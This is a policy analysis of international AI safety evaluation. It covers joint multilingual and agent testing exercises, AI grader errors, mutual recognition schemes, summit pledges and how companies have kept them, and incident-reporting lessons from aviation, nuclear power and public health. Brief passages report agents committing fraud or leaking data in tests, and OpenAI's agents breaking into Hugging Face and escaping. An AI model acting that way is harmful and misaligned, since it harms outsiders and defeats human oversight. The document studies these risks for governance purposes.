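*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nine participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran all the tests, and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

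The exercise gives more evidence about graders than about agreement between laboratories. An AI model graded every answer, and people then checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Japan's institute looked at 400 Japanese answers from one model. People judged 81 of them unacceptable, and the AI grader had caught only 41 of those. For the other model, it had caught 11 of the 30 answers that people judged unacceptable.

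Human graders also disagreed with one another. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the detail was enough to act on. Some of the difference was legal. Canada's institute pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe it no longer tested for infringement under Canadian law. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

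#### Agents, July 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same nine members then tested agents. Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. On average, one agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of the tasks and the other in about 23%. AI graders did worse than before, disagreeing with people in roughly a quarter of cases.

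Britain led the work on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of exercises, with ten attempts per task. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office ran tests itself. The American institute was not listed as a participant, but one of the two sets came from its code.

The three bodies first ran a common baseline to align their set-ups, and then each varied different settings. This is an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but it gives little evidence about whether they would reach the same conclusion if they worked separately.

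Faults in the test environment were common. On one of the two sets, a search of the logs found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A country that received only the final score would have mistaken these failures for a lack of skill.

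Summaries can also mislead. In the detailed analysis, a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The summary of findings, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats, swaps the two models.

### What does reliance require?

Suppose Kenya's institute wants to use a British evaluation of the model behind the waterworks agent. It would need to know five things.

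- **Methods:** The British tasks must resemble the agent's work in Kenya, including its language. In the exercise on ten languages, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.
- **Error:** Kenya needs to know how far the result might move if another institute ran the test. Laboratories in other fields find this out by testing identical samples separately and only then comparing results. AI institutes could do the same with a frozen copy of a model.
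- **Access:** A test with the safeguards on cannot stand in for one with them off. Nor does good access guarantee a useful result, the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).
- **Security:** Britain will send its logs only if it believes that Kenya can protect them.
- **Trust in the tester:** Kenya must believe that the British staff are competent and free to publish bad news.

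Singapore has begun to address the competence of testing firms with an AI testing accreditation scheme announced in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). This accreditation helps another country, such as Kenya, only if that country also trusts the body that grants it.

These requirements grow stricter as a country relies more on the foreign test. The table shows four degrees of reliance.

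| Degree of reliance | What a country accepts from abroad | The Network's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Advice on how to test | Partly there; the guide mainly covers automated tests of models |
| Joint tests | Help with running and checking a test | Yes, in three exercises on method |
| Shared results | Findings that inform its own decision | Published reports, but no announced system for exchanging confidential ones |
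| Mutual recognition | A foreign test or certificate in place of its own | None |

The Network has therefore progressed as far as joint tests, and two of its members, the American and British institutes, have gone further on their own. They jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, as Hersey notes. In 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results, which other governments could use.

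### What did older recognition schemes demand?

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1998, covers security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. About 30 countries belong to it. A licensed laboratory tests a named version of a product against a common standard, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members then accept the certificate without repeating the test.

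Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members watch its national body handle real cases, and they return periodically to check again. Many members accept certificates but do not issue them, so a country can benefit without building its own laboratories. Since 2014, the arrangement has covered only fairly basic levels of testing unless members have agreed on detailed requirements for the type of product being tested. A member can also refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

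The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a less demanding arrangement run by regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. It has been fully operational since 2017. Each year, an auditing organisation vetted by the regulators inspects a manufacturer's quality system. One audit covers all five countries' requirements, and auditors grade faults on a common scale so every regulator can read the report the same way.

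Each regulator then makes its own decision, and no country has to approve a device because another one did. Canada requires these audits for most devices above the lowest risk class, while the US Food and Drug Administration can use them in place of its routine inspections.

The medical programme is the better model for frontier AI, because it lets countries share evidence while they still disagree about acceptable risk. It also examines a company's procedures, and an AI developer's procedures change more slowly than its models. An audit of whether a developer's staff act on alerts might still be useful a year later, when a score for one model would be out of date. But the medical regulators started with legal powers over manufacturers and an established international standard for quality systems, and most AI institutes have neither.

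### Are AI tests mature enough?

The case for starting now is that evaluators have been able to find the causes of their disagreements so far. In the pilot, three teams that met weekly explained a gap of several points within about two months. Some results are also easy to verify. If an agent takes over a test network, another institute can read in the logs how it did so and repeat the attack. Waiting would leave any country without a laboratory relying on the developer's word.

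The case against relying on another country's evaluation is that the pilot used easy questions with known answers, while the results of tests for dangerous abilities depend much more on the evaluator's skill and budget. AI graders miss many bad answers, and agents fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Common Criteria took years to negotiate, and tests such as Zero Energy can go out of date in much less time.

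Each side is right about one kind of result. A second country can check evidence of a successful attack, even if it would have tested the model differently, but a failed attack does not offer similar proof that the model lacks the ability. Governments could therefore begin with one-way recognition, in which they accept each other's findings that a model has a dangerous ability but do not have to accept foreign certificates of safety. If one institute showed that a model could take over a defended network, the others would treat the ability as proven unless they found a fault in the logs, which they would need to rule out cheating.

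### Changing models and secret results

A Common Criteria certificate names the exact version tested, and a manufacturer that makes a small change can submit an analysis to keep the certificate. This is harder with AI because nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are small. Claude Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower, for example, was out of date within about a month.

A model can also perform differently even with the same weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different abilities on different cloud providers, for instance because a provider stores its numbers less precisely or limits how much text it can take in. A usable foreign report would therefore have to identify both the weights and how the tester ran them. For an open-weight model, the recipient can compute a digital fingerprint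 of the file and compare it with the tester's. For a closed model, the recipient has to trust the developer or repeat a few of the tests on the public version.

Secrecy is a harder problem because a foreign government might learn the result of a test but not the tasks behind it, as with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have shared intelligence for decades and could probably arrange access among themselves. Kenya has no such arrangement. Its experts might be able to inspect the evidence at the tester's site without taking a copy home, but the tester may not allow even that for the most sensitive tests.

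### National interest and China

The US Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American industry. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models may well be right, but a government deciding whether to buy American or Chinese AI would reasonably want a second opinion from a country that sells neither.

Singapore is well placed to provide an evaluation that other countries could rely on. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's government in October 2026, promising technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. However, Anthropic is cooperating willingly, and such a memorandum gives Singapore no obvious way to insist on a test the company dislikes.

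China is outside the Network, so no agreed procedure links its tests to those of the ten members. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan Kiat How, Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, told a forum on China in September that countries could find common ground on evaluation despite regulating AI differently. Repeating the 2024 pilot with a Chinese laboratory would be a simple first step. Both sides could run the same harmless benchmark on the same open-weight model and compare logs, without revealing an unreleased model or a dangerous method. That would show whether their basic methods agree. For closed models, each government would still depend on the other country's companies for access.

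## Have governments and companies kept the promises made at AI summits?

Governments have kept their promises to set up a network of AI institutes and publish a scientific report, but they missed their deadline for proposing shared limits on risk. Of the 20 companies that signed the main company pledge, made in Seoul in 2024, 12 published a safety framework by the deadline or soon after. But several of the most important signatories have since weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

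The summits began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the resulting promises is legally binding. The table lists the main promises on testing, reporting and risk thresholds. It also includes the Paris Call, from a separate meeting in November 2026.

| Promise | Deadline | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
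| Bletchley, companies: open models to government testing before release | None | Three of four developers had not given the agreed access by April 2024; UK AISI has tested several models since, but not all | Partly kept, and late |
| Seoul, companies: publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Paris summit, February 2025 | 12 of 20 signatories | Partly kept |
| Seoul, companies: "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | None | Four leading signatories have weakened their own versions | Weakened |
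| Seoul, companies: "work toward information sharing" | None | An exchange between members of an industry body, with no public details of cases | Hard to verify |
| Seoul, governments: develop an international network for AI safety science | None | Launched in November 2024 | Kept |
| Seoul, ministers: develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Paris summit, February 2025 | Nothing concrete in the Paris statement | Missed |
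| Paris 2025, governments: general principles for AI | None | Nothing concrete on safety | Nothing to check |
| New Delhi 2026, companies: share statistics on how people use AI, and test models in more languages | None | No agreed targets | Hard to judge |
| Paris Call, November 2026: outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts | None | Less than a month old | Too recent to judge |

### Testing before release

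At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given UK AISI the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The agreement did not specify the details that determine whether a test is useful, such as how many days testers get and whether they can switch off safeguards. A company could intend to cooperate and still never agree on the terms.

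Access improved later, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But companies can still refuse access, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026.

### The Seoul pledge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, Meta and OpenAI from the United States, Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. Four more joined later. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to:

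- assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it
- tell the public how it is carrying out these promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information
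- publish a safety framework by the Paris summit

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, which covered future models but not its current ones, and it published a full version in August. METR's December 2025 update still counted twelve companies.

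According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

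Some of the eight have an excuse, because the pledge covers only frontier models and a company such as Samsung may never have built one. But they knew this when they signed, and the deadline has no exception for companies without frontier models. Mistral's excuse is weaker because it sells advanced models. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, since businesses that use Mistral's models can build in the safety controls they need. That might justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral should still have one.

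### Would any of them stop?

The developer of the waterworks agent might set the threshold at a model that can take over a town's control systems without human help. Under the Seoul wording, the company would have to abandon the model if it reached that threshold and no safeguard could reduce the risk.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. On this account, none of the five leading signatories with a framework has a firm, unconditional promise to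 stop.

The companies' best argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone will lose ground to careless ones, which may leave the world no safer. This argument is serious, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies signed a pledge that did not depend on whether their competitors also paused.

Read literally, the pledge may have allowed Anthropic to give up most of its strongest promise. One clause lets the companies' "approaches" evolve if they explain the changes publicly, and that clause covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop. Anthropic published both its new policy and its reasons.

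Frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to hold a company to any version of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, though the company may have made these changes because it was learning quickly.

Companies sometimes hold models back. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, companies judged some systems too consequential to release without strong restrictions. But a company that restricts a release can still develop the model further and use it internally.

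### Did Google break its pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. Within days, it opened the model to all users of its free app. About three weeks after the release, it published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests), and it published a fuller version in late April.

In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. They argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not free Google from its safety obligations, and that the company should have published details of its safety tests when it released the model.

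Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, some by UK AISI and other outsiders. In April, it had said it publishes a model card once a model leaves the experimental stage. But Google also told Time that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

The wording of the pledge makes a literal breach hard to prove:

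- **Testing before deployment:** Google says it ran its own safety tests before the release, and the lawmakers' complaint was mainly that it had not published the results.
- **Outside testing:** Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", so giving UK AISI the model late was not clearly a breach. It fits badly with the Bletchley promise of testing before release.
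- **Public reporting:** Companies promised to report a model's capabilities and limitations, but no deadline applies to each model. Google did report them, several weeks late by the lawmakers' standard.
- **Explaining the role of outsiders:** Companies must explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", again with no deadline.

The lawmakers have the better argument about the pledge's purpose. A safety report published after the public has the model cannot help anyone outside the company question the release. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by defining "deploy" and requiring a report on the day of release.

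The missing definition of deployment also matters for models that the public cannot use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outside testers finished testing it. If internal use counts as deployment, that testing came too late. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, showed that internal use can harm outsiders.

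### The thresholds that governments never proposed

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to work out when a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), expresses "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They described two dangerous capabilities, helping non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, but set no threshold for either.

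The Paris summit was the deadline for these proposals but had other priorities. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the final declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

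The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The two countries therefore refused for nearly opposite reasons, and firm risk thresholds might have persuaded Britain to sign but probably not the United States.

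The ministers' deadline was also unrealistic. Countries that share a threshold need to measure models in the same way, but the International Network's members did not publish their first points of agreement on methods until a year after the deadline. Some legislatures have since set their own thresholds, such as California's definition of a catastrophe.

The commitments at the New Delhi summit were less demanding. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, which dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. Companies separately committed to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments are useful but do not replace the missing thresholds. Despite the American endorsement, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

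### Promises on incident reporting

Incident reporting hardly featured in the early promises. In their Seoul statement of intent, ten governments and the EU listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take. The companies promised only to "work toward information sharing".

The main result among companies is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange information on threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the Forum did not say which firms took part or what kinds of incident they covered. Outsiders cannot tell how often the exchange is used or how serious the cases are.

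The institute also compared companies' promises to tell governments about incidents, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. This was before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Google said that it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that safeguards have not reduced. Anthropic had a detailed procedure, with an incident commander and a response team, but designed it to comply with Californian and EU law, so the legal duty seems to have had more effect than the pledge.

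Participation in the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire is also patchy. Of the six companies in the index based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

### How reliable are the scorecards?

The most transparent study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which overlap heavily with the Seoul pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

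The results on information sharing are the most relevant here. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

The scores can be too low because companies got a zero for anything they did but didn't publish, which is harsh on subjects such as security, where secrecy can be sensible. They can also be too high, because companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (76%) before the team discussed the rest, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

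A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed a company's behavior. The first companies to sign averaged 69% and the second group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its practices were already closer to the promises.

In the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, only one of which is the Seoul pledge. The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are useful as expert opinion, but they do not measure how many promises a company has kept.

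Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A different panel might have graded more generously. The index also relies partly on companies' own reports. For example, its statement that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice comes from Anthropic's answer to a survey.

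SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the safety frameworks themselves, including how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, and rated no company better than "weak". The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks, although its own panel decides the grades. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies.

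METR's comparison mainly describes what the published policies contain. Its count of twelve gives detailed and thin frameworks equal weight, and METR says that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. The count is a reliable record of who has published a policy, but not of whether they follow it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that returned to the subjects the 2025 summit had dropped. The meeting's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to creating a public repository. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover settings like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

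The promise on outside testing has more qualifications. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably comply without changing what it already does.

The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning on incidents. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments could therefore explore a mechanism and decide against it without breaking their commitment.

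The list of signatories was still changing when governments published it. The Canadian Prime Minister's version lists six countries and ten companies and says that the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Canadian text also lacks the word "verification", which the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that urgently need results.

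*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the earlier Seoul pledge, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the leading developers.

The Call sets no deadlines, and it is too early to say whether anyone has broken it. The promise of a repository will be the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the repository exists and what is in it.

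### Did the pledges prepare the way for law, or delay it?

The case that the pledges helped lead to legislation is strongest in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul. According to the law's opening findings, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough.

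SB 53 also fixes some of the pledge's faults. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time of deployment, which generally means making the model available to others. Under that rule, Google could not have used the label "experimental" to justify publishing its report weeks after the release.

The safety frameworks that companies pledged at the Seoul summit did not lead to the EU's AI Act, which member states gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the pledge was announced. The frameworks may have helped companies comply with the EU's later Code of Practice, which also requires one.

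Britain offers the best evidence of delay. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that three of the four developers had not provided the access promised at Bletchley. The department responsible replied that the new agreements in Seoul, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves". Britain still does not require testing before release.

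According to Wang and colleagues, companies intended to follow the White House promises only until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years after the companies made those promises, Congress has not passed such rules.

The same companies made much the same promises everywhere, but California passed a law while Britain and the US Congress did not, so the promises cannot be the main reason for either outcome. There is better evidence that they helped shape laws than that they delayed them, because the idea of a published framework appeared in the pledge before it appeared in the statute. Showing that they delayed laws would require knowing what Britain would have done without them.

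But a law that makes companies obey the frameworks they publish also gives them a reason to publish less demanding ones. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, though the timing does not prove a connection and Anthropic gave other reasons. Legislators could remove the incentive by setting minimum thresholds, but they would need the agreement on severe risks that ministers failed to reach before the Paris summit.

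## What made international reporting and inspection work in other industries?

International reporting works best in aviation, where crashes are hard to hide, pilots who report candidly can avoid punishment, and countries can restrict airlines from places with poor oversight. The nuclear and public health treaties also oblige governments to warn one another quickly, but neither penalises a government that stays silent. AI meets some of the conditions that helped aviation, but in its early stages an AI incident is often more like a disease outbreak than a plane crash, because it may go unnoticed for weeks and the first people to see it may not understand it.

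### Aviation

#### Crashes

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on civil aviation, and its Annex 13 covers accident investigations. Suppose an airliner built in France, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline crashes in Peru. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, sets out what happens next. Peru must promptly notify the other three countries and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. Each of the three has the right to send a representative with technical advisers.

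Peru's investigators must be independent of its aviation regulator. If the crash attracts a lot of public attention, they should publish the established facts within 30 days. They later send a draft of the final report to the other countries for comment, and should publish the report within 12 months if possible. If Peru doesn't investigate, one of the other countries can ask to take over, and should go ahead if Peru doesn't reply within 30 days.

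AI has no equivalent. In the waterworks case, such a rule would bring together investigators from Kenya, Ireland and the United States.

According to ICAO, the sole purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent accidents, so courts have to settle blame separately. Governments often fail to complete their reports, and ICAO cannot fine them for it. *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, cites a review of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023, which found that only 63% had completed reports. The most common cause of delay is a parallel criminal case, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and national security is another frequent cause.

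#### Near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

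The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that reports could not go to the regulator and suggested sending them to NASA, which does not punish pilots. NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 with FAA funding.

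NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days. If they see a hazard, they send an alert, without the reporter's name, to whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order a fix. They may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, add the more useful reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

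In return for reporting, a pilot who broke a rule gets limited immunity. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it

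Reporting is voluntary, so a pilot who says nothing breaks none of the system's rules but has no immunity if the FAA finds out about the incident. Because the immunity excludes accidents, it resembles the narrow safe harbour for AI near misses discussed above. However, it protects individuals, who might otherwise lose their livelihood, whereas most AI proposals would protect companies.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. This partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's worry that near-miss reports would bury the important ones. A large volume is manageable if experts sort the reports, although AI companies' billions of model runs could produce far more reports.

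The FAA is still extending this kind of protection. In October 2026, it made safety information exempt from most freedom-of-information requests when companies and other groups voluntarily give it to a government-industry partnership. The exemption does not cover reckless conduct, deliberate falsification or possible crimes (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

But candid reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found 15,214 cases of helicopters and commercial aircraft coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The head of the NTSB, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration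 (FAA) could have used at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act in time.

#### Audits of governments

ICAO also audits how well each government supervises aviation, using a standard list of questions. By the end of 2024, it had audited 187 of 193 member states. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67%, with accident investigation the weakest area at 56.05%. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 scores had risen, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of about 15.

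If a country lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to every member. ICAO declared one for Thailand in 2015. The FAA then downgraded Thailand's rating, which limited Thai airlines' flights to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). Thailand created a new aviation authority, and ICAO lifted the concern in 2017. The Phuket News reports that Thailand's score rose from 33.53% in 2015 to a preliminary 91.35% in 2025, although the 2025 figure covers only the new authority's areas of responsibility.

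ICAO's audit of Thailand had consequences because other governments trusted it and could decide which airlines landed on their territory. ICAO could not have punished Thailand by itself.

Flying is now extremely safe. ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million commercial flights in 2025, four of them fatal. The reporting system is only part of the reason, since aircraft, navigation and training also improved, and nobody can measure how many crashes reporting has prevented.

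### Nuclear power

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation that morning. Governments responded quickly, adopting the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in September at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's members. It entered into force on 27 October.

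The treaty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The operator tells its national regulator under domestic law. The government must then notify the countries that are or may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, which runs an emergency centre around the clock. It must do so "forthwith", but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. It must also supply the time, place and nature of the accident, and other facts that help those countries protect people. Governments don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

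The treaty lets a government give some information in confidence, but it does not protect an engineer who raises the alarm. It also sets no penalty for a government that fails to report. A dispute over that failure could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but countries can opt out of both.

Officials rate the severity of nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Near misses that harmed nobody but weakened a plant's safety systems can rate as high as 3. Each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 the day after the earthquake, level 5 within a week, and level 7, the same as Chernobyl, a month later. If the US agencies write the severity scale that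 their guidance on AI control incidents left for later, they should expect companies to revise their first ratings, and should not let a low first rating end a company's duty to report.

The convention's record since Chernobyl is mixed. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima earthquake, but information came so slowly that the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for more. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no government ever reported a release. The amounts were harmless in Europe, so the treaty may not have required a report. Still, the case shows that neighbouring countries can detect a release even when a government refuses to explain it.

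Nuclear companies also check one another. Three years after Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send teams to inspect each other's plants and keep the results confidential. They have a strong reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close others. After Fukushima, Germany permanently shut eight of its reactors, although none had had an accident.

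### Public health

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) the following February. It had killed 774 people by the time countries contained it in July 2003. The International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report a new disease.

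WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005 and replaced the list with a general test. A government asks four questions about an unusual outbreak:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two positive answers oblige the government to notify WHO. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and new types of human influenza always count.

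A report starts with a doctor or laboratory and passes through local health officials to the national government, which has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. The government then has 24 hours to notify WHO. Every country must keep a contact point available at all times. Australia had no such contact point for AI in the Medicare case.

WHO can act on news stories and tips without waiting for a government to report. It can keep a source's identity confidential when there is good reason, and it can ask the government to verify the information. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries, but it cannot impose a penalty.

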